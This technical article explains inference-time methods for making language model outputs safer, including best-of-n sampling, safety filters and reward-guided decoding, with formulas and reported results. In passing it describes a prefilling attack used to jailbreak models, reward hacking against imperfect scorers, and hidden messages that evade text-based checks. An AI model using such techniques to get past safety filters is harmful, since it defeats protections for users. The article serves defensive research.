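# Token-level and sequence-level search for safer language model outputs at inference time

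## Searching for a safer output: tokens, responses and scorers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers mostly make such a model safer by training it further, which changes the model itself. Further training is expensive and can damage other abilities, and Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) add in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that developers have to repeat it whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and work on its output at inference time, meaning while the model is answering a user. The software generates several candidate pieces of text with the unmodified model, called the base model, and keeps those that a second model rates well.

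### One prompt, many responses

The base model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt plus the response so far is called the prefix. The loop stops when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

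This is autoregressive generation, and it gives every complete response a definite probability. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods, write it as a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

where π stands for the base model and $y_{1:t-1}$ for the tokens before position t.

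The software must still choose a token. Greedy search always takes the most probable one, but it can miss a more probable sequence because a very probable word may follow a less probable one. The common alternative is to draw the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, from low values that favour the most probable tokens to high values that make the probabilities more even.

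One prompt can yield both safe and unsafe responses because the model draws tokens at random. Asked the harmless question "How do I unblock a kitchen sink?", a model might recommend a plunger and hot water in one run. In another, it might recommend a chemical drain cleaner and, if that fails, adding a different brand on top, which can release toxic gas. The two responses may diverge at a single early word, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

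The same thing happens with requests that are themselves dangerous. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) assigns each prompt a probability that a response drawn from the model is harmful. For many prompts, that probability is small but not zero. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes models that refuse a request under one random seed (the number that starts the random draws) and comply under another.

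Testing a model once per prompt is not enough to show that it is safe, because its responses to the same prompt can vary. Search depends on this variation. If the base model gave the drain-cleaner answer every time, there would be nothing better to select. The success of search therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the base model assigns to the responses the search is looking for.

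### What a scorer measures

The software selects between responses or prefixes using a scorer, which is any learned model that gives each one a number. Scorers differ in what their numbers mean, and this determines how the numbers can safely be used.

A reward model predicts which responses people prefer. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the usual construction: a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, trained on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that response a beats response b is

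$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

where r is the score. Only the difference between the scores appears here. Add ten to every score for a given prompt and the predictions stay the same, so a reward of 2 means "better than a reward of 1 for this prompt" and nothing more. That is enough for ranking candidates. It gives no line below which a response is unacceptable.

A cost model, which predicts how harmful a response is, can supply that line. The split between reward and cost comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Its annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a thorough answer to a dangerous question can be both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. They also labeled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. The reward model is trained on the helpfulness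 rankings, and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels set the cost model's zero point, because training pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies a weakness in *Safe RLHF*'s recipe. Even when both responses in a pair are harmless, the ranking forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. Rankings also outnumber labels, since ten responses to a prompt give ten labels but 45 pairs. A good answer's cost can therefore rise above zero. This problem is worst for methods that discard every response above zero, and the paper proposes training on safe/unsafe labels alone.

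A scorer trained that way is a safety classifier. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one version that labels a complete response safe, controversial or unsafe, and another that classifies each token as it appears. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a token-level classifier that outputs, at each position, the probability that the response so far is unsafe.

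Token-by-token classifiers judge only the text so far, which limits their use in search. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a half-finished sentence about what one needs to synthesise a compound, which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. According to *FreoStream* (2026), not seeing the rest of the response leads these classifiers to block sensitive but benign text and to miss harm that a disguised request has set up. In training their classifier, Lenin and colleagues label the tokens before the harm begins as safe, even in responses that later become unsafe, so even a flawless version would not warn of harm to come. That suits a system that cuts off a response once harm appears, but a search procedure has to choose between continuations before then, so it needs to predict how they will end.

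### The distribution the search aims at

Returning the highest-scoring text that exists might look like the natural goal. It is a poor one. Scorers make mistakes, and the text with the very highest score may look nothing like anything the base model would write. Most methods aim, exactly or roughly, at a compromise: raise the expected score, but pay a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the notation of Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, slightly simplified, the aim is to find the distribution q over responses that maximises

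$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The solution is the tilted distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

which is the base model's own distribution reweighted in favour of high-scoring responses. The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the scorer is a cost model, its number enters with a minus sign.

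The constant β sets how much the score counts relative to the base model's probabilities. When one response scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.5 and 22,000 when β is 0.1. A very large β leaves the base model's probabilities almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring responses. A response that the base model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its score.

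The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far q has moved from the base model π. It is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under q and its probability under π. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and q keeps only the safe responses in their original proportions. Each safe response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/p). This is about 0.7 if half the responses are safe, and about 6.9 if only one in a thousand is.

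So a large divergence is not itself damage, and on some prompts any safe answer requires one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses divergence as a proxy for the loss of other abilities, which is reasonable on average but weak evidence about any single response.

The tilted distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard result set out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025). In effect, inference-time search is an attempt to sample from the model that ideal training would have produced, without doing the training.

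### From whole responses to next tokens

The trouble is that the formula rates whole responses, while the base model writes one token at a time. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every possible response. The value function connects the two levels. It is the expected final score of a response, given its prefix and the base model's usual way of continuing:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \mid x, y_{1:t} \,\big]$$

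If a safe response scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0, V is the chance that the finished response will be safe. A classifier applied only to the text so far does not estimate this chance.

For the tilted distribution, the quantity to forecast is the exponentiated score. Call its expectation W:

$$W(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{1:t} \,\big]$$

Rohatgi and colleagues give the short derivation that follows. To find the tilted probability of a prefix, add up the tilted probabilities of all the complete responses that begin with it. The sum is the base model's probability of the prefix times the average weight of its endings:

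$$\pi^*(y_{1:t} \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_{1:t} \mid x)\, W(x, y_{1:t})}{Z(x)}$$

Write the same equation for the prefix one token shorter and divide. Z(x) cancels. With s as shorthand for that shorter prefix (the prompt x and the tokens before position t), what remains is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s) = \pi(y_t \mid s) \cdot \frac{W(s, y_t)}{W(s)}$$

Multiplying each token's ordinary probability by the factor by which that token improves the response's prospects makes the finished responses follow the tilted distribution exactly.

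The sink question can illustrate this with invented numbers. The response so far is "Start with a", and the base model gives "plunger" probability 0.6 and "chemical" probability 0.4. Responses that continue with "plunger" end safely 95% of the time, and those that continue with "chemical" 50% of the time. If β gives a safe response ten times the weight of an unsafe one, W is 9.55 after "plunger" (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1) and 5.5 after "chemical". Multiplying by 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling gives 72% for "plunger" and 28% for "chemical". This correctly keeps "chemical" as an option, because half of the responses that continue with it are safe.

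Many practical methods instead multiply each token's probability by $e^{V/\beta}$, the exponential of the expected score rather than the expectation of the exponential. In the example, this gives 81% and 19%, which shifts the probabilities in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Einbinder and colleagues show that this rule solves a separate problem at each step, trading the expected score against the KL divergence for the next token only, as though the base model would write the rest unaided. Mudgal and colleagues, who use this rule, say that the token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the one over whole responses.

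Both V and W are hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, a prefix has $10^{500}$ possible continuations, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing the exact value is typically intractable. Practical methods therefore estimate the value or replace it. To estimate it, developers let the base model finish many responses, score the finished text, and train a network to predict that score from each prefix. It takes less work to apply a scorer built for complete responses to incomplete ones, in the hope that a good beginning predicts a good end. With either method, the guarantee in the derivation no longer holds, and small errors in the estimate can build up over a long response.

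### Whole responses, blocks and single tokens

Search methods differ most visibly in how much text they generate between choices. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) separates algorithms that work on individual tokens from those that work on partial or full sequences. Methods can fall anywhere between these extremes, and the sink question can illustrate the range.

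At the sequence level, the base model writes several complete answers, for example four, one of which recommends the second brand of drain cleaner. The scorer rates each complete answer, which is what most scorers were trained to do, and the software returns the highest-rated one. This is best-of-n sampling with n equal to four. The user gets an answer exactly as the base model wrote it, but sees none of it until all four are finished.

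Block search chooses between candidate continuations every few tokens. Suppose the answer so far reads "Use a drain cleaner. If the sink is still blocked," and the base model proposes four continuations of a dozen tokens each. One says to flush the pipe with water and call a plumber. Another says to pour in a different product. The danger of mixing products is apparent within the block, so even a scorer that is poor at predicting how the response will continue can catch it. The software keeps the best block, discards the others, and generates four more. Ten rounds generate about as much text as four complete answers, but the final response has gone through ten selections instead of one. The user can also start reading once the first block is chosen.

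Token-level search chooses among possible next tokens at every step. After "Start with a", the software has to compare "plunger" with "chemical" before the text contains anything hazardous. It may change their probabilities, as reward-guided decoding does, or block a token entirely. Either way, it has to predict how the response will continue. A classifier applied to the text so far would not flag "Start with a chemical", whereas a good value function would already give it a lower score because of what might follow.

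These methods differ only in block length. When the block is the whole response, the method is best-of-n, and when it is one token, the method chooses among single tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues' derivation also covers this range, since each of its steps can be one token or a chunk of several.

No choice of how much text to score at a time, from single tokens to whole responses, is best in every respect. The most obvious drawbacks are extra computation and delay, which don't always increase together. Generating four complete answers in parallel takes four times the computation of generating one, but the wait may be little longer than for the slowest of the four. Myopia, which means choosing a token that looks good now but makes a good or safe ending unlikely, becomes a greater danger as the scorer has to judge shorter fragments.

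The methods also differ in how much they exploit errors in the scorer. They all search for high-scoring responses, and some high scores are mistakes, so a harder search can find more responses that the scorer wrongly rates highly. The last thing to compare is how much helpfulness each method loses for the harm it avoids. A system that refused every question would be safe but useless. Einbinder and colleagues describe a less obvious loss, the unnecessary intervention, in which a method alters a response that would have been safe anyway. For example, replacing advice to use a plunger on a blocked sink with a vaguer answer makes the response less helpful and no safer.

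## Sampling whole responses and keeping the best

Best-of-n is the simplest way to search over whole responses. The base model answers the same prompt n times independently, and the software returns the response that the scorer rates highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model can be the scorer even though its scores have no fixed zero.

Best-of-n needs responses that differ, which in practice means sampling at a temperature above zero. Larsen found that the rate at which models flipped between refusing and complying was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and identifies temperature 0 as the most stable setting for safety-critical uses. Temperature 0 makes sense for a system that samples once, but under best-of-n it removes much of the variation that the scorer has to choose from.

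Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made early use of best-of-n as an evaluation tool in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They tested whether people would like the summaries that a scorer rated highest, comparing several scorers and selecting from as many as 2,048 candidates at a time, but they called the technique inefficient. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions using a web browser, used best-of-n to produce the model's answers, with n set to 4, 16 or 64. This required more computation per answer but no extra training. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

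Measured by the reward model's own scores, the win rate would have been much higher. If 65 responses are drawn and one is set aside as the rival, each of the 65 is equally likely to have the top score, so the best of the other 64 beats the rival 64 times out of 65, or 98.5%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n win rate by this measure is at most n/(n+1), since ties only lower it. The gap between 98.5% and 68% comes partly from the reward model's errors and partly from ordinary disagreement among people.

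### Adding a safety filter

The most helpful response can also be the most harmful, so developers combine sampling with a safety filter, which scores each response and rejects any that score below a threshold. The example below uses the sink question to show how the variants differ. The scores are invented, and the filter passes any response with a safety score of at least 0.8.

| Order | Advice in the response | Safety score | Reward |
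|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drain cleaner, then a second brand on top | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Call a plumber | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Plunger and hot water, with instructions | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Take off and clean the pipe under the sink | 0.97 | 1.2 |

Plain best-of-four returns the first response, which could gas the user.

Under reject and resample, the software draws one response at a time and returns the first that passes. Here it rejects the drain cleaner answer and returns "Call a plumber", without generating the better answers. If w is the probability that a response passes, the software needs 1/w draws on average. That is 1.25 draws when 80% of responses pass and 1,000 when 0.1% do, so any real system must limit the number of draws.

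Constrained best-of-n draws all four responses, removes those that fail the filter, and returns the highest-reward response among the rest, which is the plunger. If nothing passes, it abstains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, state the rule formally:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \,:\, \hat{g}(x,y_i) \ge b} \hat{r}(x, y_i)$$

where ĝ is the safety score, b the threshold and r̂ the reward. In their experiments the filter is Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, with b at 0.95, and the ranking comes from the *Safe RLHF* reward model. A real filter also lets some unsafe responses through, and Wachi and colleagues show that the ranking step can then favour them.

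This method was in use before it had its current name. The Google chatbot described in *LaMDA* (2022) removed candidate responses whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by quality, giving three times as much weight to making sense as to being specific or interesting.

An advantage of reject and resample is that it leaves the base model's first response unchanged if that response passes the safety filter. Constrained best-of-n usually replaces it with one that the reward model scores higher. This helps the user if the higher-scoring response is more helpful, but otherwise the change is unnecessary.

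A penalty can replace the filter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* subtracts from each response's reward a multiple of the amount by which its cost exceeds a limit. If the multiple is large enough, a response clearly over the limit scores below every response within it, so the penalty works like a filter. A smaller, calibrated penalty would let helpfulness offset some harm. With ten samples, the paper reports over 90% safe responses, against 60% for *Safe RLHF*. If all ten candidates are over the limit, the penalty method still selects one of them, while constrained best-of-n returns nothing.

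### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses, and for years researchers measured the change with a simple formula for the KL divergence from the base model:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see where it comes from, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has rank u with density $n u^{n-1}$, so selection makes a response at rank u that many times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses:

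$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). For n = 64 it is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats, so quadrupling the number of samples adds only 1.34 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues gave this formula as the exact divergence, and many later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats the ranks as continuous, which assumes that each response is too improbable for the model to write twice, but real models do repeat responses. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2,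 about 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

The formula is close to exact when n times the probability of the returned response is small, as it usually is for long, varied answers. It is loose for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same reply each time. The same should be true of prompts that a model mostly refuses with one stock sentence, so the formula probably overstates how far best-of-n shifts the model's outputs there. This error is at least conservative, because published comparisons that relied on the formula made best-of-n look more disruptive than it is.

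Best-of-n can return only a response that is among the n samples, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, however bad the scorer is. If the base model writes a particular catastrophic answer once in a million responses, best-of-16 with a broken scorer returns it at most 16 times in a million.

Reject and resample has no such ceiling. It makes every passing response 1/w times as likely, with a divergence of log(1/w), and w can be tiny. If one response in sixteen meets the developer's reward threshold, the average number of draws is 16. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, the returned response then scores higher than a single response from the base model 96.9% of the time, with a divergence of 2.77. Best-of-16 does so at most 94.1% of the time, with a divergence of no more than 1.84. Reject and resample therefore gets a higher score from the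 same average computation, but best-of-n stays closer to the base model.

### What sampling cannot find

The n-fold limit applies to good responses too. With a perfect filter, which passes every safe response and no unsafe one, constrained best-of-n fails only if all n samples are unsafe. If each sample is unsafe with probability q, this happens with probability $q^n$.

| Unsafe share of samples | All 4 unsafe | All 16 unsafe | All 32 unsafe | Samples needed to get below 1% |
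|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3 |
| 50% | 6.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 90% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 44 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4,603 |

When the base model is mostly safe on a prompt, a handful of samples nearly always includes a safe response. If 90% of its responses are unsafe, there is still about a one-in-thirty chance that thirty-two samples include no safe one. Each further tenfold drop in the share of safe responses requires about ten times as many samples for the same chance of finding one. Even with a better filter, the method cannot reliably find responses that the base model hardly ever writes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make the same point about quality in general, that the number of samples must be very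 large if the base model puts much less probability on good responses than the model one hopes to match.

These figures are also the best case. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that repeated sampling makes a correct answer more likely to appear among the responses but does not ensure that the system selects it.

An average unsafe rate can hide prompts on which the model rarely or never gives a safe response. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 20% of the time. If the risk is 20% on every prompt, drawing four samples and applying a perfect filter leaves 0.16% of prompts without a safe response. But the same average could come from a model that always answers a fifth of the prompts unsafely and the rest safely, and more samples wouldn't help with that fifth. To predict how much best-of-n will help, developers have to sample each test prompt many times and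 measure its unsafe rate separately.

Developers can use data to choose n, the number of responses to sample. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, do this for question answering, where the danger is a wrong answer. They draw repeated samples for a set of held-out questions and count how often the first s samples contain no acceptable answer. From this count they compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate for new questions, then pick the smallest s that keeps the bound below a target. If even the maximum number of samples is not enough, the system abstains. The same procedure could set n for a safety filter, but its guarantee covers only the average over questions like the held-out ones and doesn't extend to an unusual prompt written by an attacker.

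### When every candidate is bad

Plain best-of-n always returns a response. If all sixteen candidates are unacceptable, the user gets the least bad one, with no indication that every candidate was unacceptable. An ordinary reward model cannot detect this because its scores only rank responses.

Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, proposes to change the reward model's training data. Annotators who compare responses also get the option of rejecting them all. The probability that an annotator picks response i out of J candidates is then

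$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything, an option with a score fixed at zero. This gives the scores a meaningful zero point. R is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would choose the response over rejecting all of them, so a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt" and a negative one means "better to return nothing". The standard can vary with the prompt: annotators may forgive a small error in a story that they would not forgive in a factual answer.

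Rho tested the idea on a small scale. A model with 270 million parameters continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the human judge, accepting positive text and rejecting negative text. As the number of samples n rose from 1 to 32, the number of selected responses that were unacceptable but rated acceptable by the reward model rose from 104 to 210, because more samples gave bad responses more chances to score well by chance.

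In 387 of the 2,000 cases tallied for n = 32, the highest-scoring response was unacceptable. The reward model scored 177 of these responses below zero, but plain best-of-n would still return them. Abstaining whenever the top score is negative would withhold all 177, along with 74 acceptable responses, which is a worthwhile tradeoff and requires only one extra comparison.

Rho's stricter version raises the acceptance threshold as it draws more samples, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is more likely to be high by luck than a single score is. The software draws 16 responses and returns the best if it scores above 0.60. Otherwise it draws 16 more and requires a score above 0.75. This cut the wrongly accepted responses from 210 to 63, but it also withheld 548 acceptable ones, so the share of acceptable top-scoring responses that it returned fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The system would abstain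 in 44% of cases. The experiment tested the tone of movie reviews with simulated annotators, so these percentages won't carry over to harmful content, though a stricter threshold will probably still reduce wrongly accepted responses and increase wrongly withheld ones.

How serious an abstention is depends on what the software does next. It might show a fixed refusal or, as Rho suggests for customer service, pass the conversation to a human. Either is better than a dangerous answer, but frequent abstention can make a system's safety figures look better than they should. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) counts abstention as safe by definition. Wachi and colleagues calculate their rates of unsafe output only over the cases the system answered. Both conventions are reasonable, but the resulting figures are hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

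### What the method needs

Best-of-n needs only samples from the base model and a way to score them, which Sriraman and Block call sample-and-evaluate access. It doesn't use the model's weights or token probabilities, so a developer can run it on a commercial model that returns only text. The scorer can come from a different company and split text into different tokens, because it scores only finished responses. Sriraman and Block prove that, if the reward model usually ranks typical responses correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good at beating ordinary responses in pairwise comparisons as any method limited to samples and scores. The choice of n matters because too many samples make reward hacking more likely.

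Some protections need more access to the models. Kalai and colleagues worry about harms that no scorer could recognise from the text, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary prose. Their method draws a response from one of several models and computes its probability under each model. It tends to reject a response that is far more probable under one model than under the others, and it abstains after a set number of failed rounds. An interface that returns only text does not supply the whole-response probabilities this method requires from every model.

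## Reweighting each next token with a scorer

Unlike best-of-n, reward-guided decoding steps in at every token. The software takes the base model's next-token probabilities, raises those of tokens that lead to well-rated prefixes, lowers the others, and draws from the result. With s for the prefix so far and v for a candidate token, the rule is

$$\pi'(v \mid s) \propto \pi(v \mid s)\, e^{\,w \cdot \text{score}(s,\,v)}$$

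where score(s, v) is the scorer's number for the prefix with v added. The weight w is 1/β in the notation used earlier, and the sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the base model gives token A probability 0.7 and token B probability 0.3, and the scorer rates the prefix 0.2 with A added and 0.9 with B added. With a weight of 2, A's probability is multiplied by $e^{0.4}$, about 1.49, which gives 1.04. B's is multiplied by $e^{1.8}$, about 6.05, which gives 1.81. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives about 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B, so B is now the more likely token.

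Only the gap between the two scores affects the result, so the scorer doesn't need a fixed zero. The size of the gap matters, unlike in best-of-n, where only the order of the scores does. If the scores in the example are chances of a safe ending, a weight of 2 still leaves the riskier token with a 37% chance, and getting that below 1% takes a weight of about 7.8. No finite weight removes the token completely, but a hard threshold can.

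The scale of the score matters too. If the score is the logarithm of the chance that the finished response will be safe, and w is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the rule multiplies each token's probability by that chance. In the sink example, 0.6 × 0.95 for "plunger" and 0.4 × 0.5 for "chemical" rescale to 74% and 26%. This is Bayes' rule, so if the chances are exact, the finished responses follow the base model's distribution restricted to safe responses. Mudgal and colleagues trace the idea to FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein. Later methods mostly kept the multiplication and changed the scorer.

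### Borrowing a reward model built for finished responses

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) avoids training a new scorer by applying an ordinary reward model, trained on pairs of complete responses, to prefixes. At each step, it appends each of the base model's k most probable tokens to the text and scores the k results. It then adds the reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the base model's own score for each token. A greedy version picks the token with the highest total, and a random version samples from the k tokens. Neither version can choose a token outside the top k, however safe it is.

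Khanov and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred replies. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy search, and GPT-4 judged the ARGS response better or equally good 64.33% of the time.

The first figure is weak evidence because the same reward model steered the decoding and graded the results. Rewards also have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to all of them would change the percentage. The GPT-4 comparison is more informative, though it counts ties and mixes harmlessness with accuracy and helpfulness. Increasing w beyond a certain point lowered even the average reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight makes decoding myopic, favouring short-term rewards over the response as a whole.

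In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) measured harm directly, on newer models. They used harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set together with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue. They also used harmless prompts from XSTest that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, and difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro.

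| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B with ARGS | Llama-3.2-3B | 3B with ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HEx-PHI) | 54.0% | 43.1% | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness score from Gemini (HH-RLHF) | 8.03 | 8.12 | 7.66 | 8.09 |
| Correct answers (MMLU-Pro) | 44.1% | 51.4% | 39.5% | 37.3% |

On the 8B model, ARGS stopped about a fifth of the successful attacks without making the model refuse more harmless prompts, but 43% of attacks still worked. On the 3B model, the attack success rate fell by three points, which is not much larger than the variation between runs, and exam accuracy also fell. The 8B model also had a stronger reward model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the scorer.

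Lin and Zhang's own method is designed to reach tokens that the base model is unlikely to choose. When the next-token probabilities are widely spread, which suggests that the model is uncertain, the method inserts a token chosen from the reward model's gradient. The gradient indicates which replacement would raise the reward fastest. The base model continues from that token, and after a few attempts the method keeps the continuation with the highest reward. On the 8B model, this cut successful attacks to 26.2%, with 3.6% of harmless prompts refused, including one that asked for Minnie Mouse's home address. In an ablation on the same model, attack success rose from 26% to 38% when the candidates came from the base model without the gradient.

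### Why a prefix score may mean nothing

ARGS needs the reward model to score incomplete responses sensibly. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that training does not guarantee this, because the training loss compares only finished answers. The model could give the partial answer "Start with a chemical" any score without changing the loss, as long as the scores of finished answers stayed the same.

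The proof treats a response's total reward as the sum of the rewards for its individual tokens. Training fixes the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. In the extreme case, the last token gets the entire reward and every other token gets zero. A reward model like this could rank finished responses perfectly, but if it were used to guide decoding, it would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged until the final token, when the content of the answer is already settled.

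This shows what could happen, but a real neural network may not do so badly. It may carry over some of what it learned from finished text, and the ARGS results on the 8B model suggest that one did. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes a small test of how well a reward model for full responses judges unfinished text. Two people picked the more promising summary from pairs cut off at various lengths. The reward model agreed with them 50% of the time when a quarter of the summary was visible, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% on complete summaries. The pattern fits the theory, but with 40 pairs spread over four lengths, it could easily be partly chance. People may also be poor at guessing how a summary will end.

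### Scorers trained on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, called PARGS, is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length i and assume that the beginning of the preferred response is the preferred beginning. The loss for that length is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{w}_{1:i}) - r(x, y^{l}_{1:i})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, $y^w$ the preferred response and $y^l$ the rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two prefix scores acquires a definite meaning. It gives the probability that a full response starting with one prefix beats a full response starting with the other, so a gap of 1 corresponds to 73%.

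The inherited label is often wrong for a prefix, because a poor response can begin well. Rashid checked this on summaries of Reddit posts by truncating each rejected summary and having the base model complete it three times. The preferred summary scored higher than these completions 62% of the time when the rejected summary was cut at a quarter of its length, and 60% when it was cut at half. The labels are therefore somewhat informative but very noisy.

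PARGS also doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one over prefixes of length i and one over prefixes of length i − 1. Each distribution treats its prefix as a complete response. They accept this because the exact calculation is intractable.

Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding uses a learned value function as the scorer, which they train in two ways. The first, based on FUDGE, trains a network on the final scores of the base model's finished responses. The second, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q trains the network to make predictions consistent with this, using the actual reward only at the end of the response. It can learn from responses that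 another model wrote, but it needs the base model's token probabilities during training.

Two related methods differ mainly in how they train the scorer. Rashid describes value-augmented sampling (Han et al., 2024) as close to controlled decoding. It also samples from the base model and scores the finished text, but it learns by temporal differences, correcting each prediction towards a later one. Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) fits prefix scores to preference data with a squared-error loss.

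If the mismatch between prefixes and finished responses were the main thing limiting ARGS, these scorers should clearly outperform it. Rashid compared them on 100 prompts per test set, using the FUDGE version of controlled decoding and a separate reward model for the final scores.

| Test set and base model | No guidance | Controlled decoding | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
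| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

PARGS clearly improves on ARGS for summaries, winning 73% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. On HH-RLHF, the only one of the three datasets with harmlessness judgements, greedy PARGS ties with greedy ARGS. The version with random draws is ahead by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.19. PARGS won 49% of the GPT-4 comparisons on this dataset and tied 11%. Training on prefixes fixes a real flaw, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps with the goal closest to safety.

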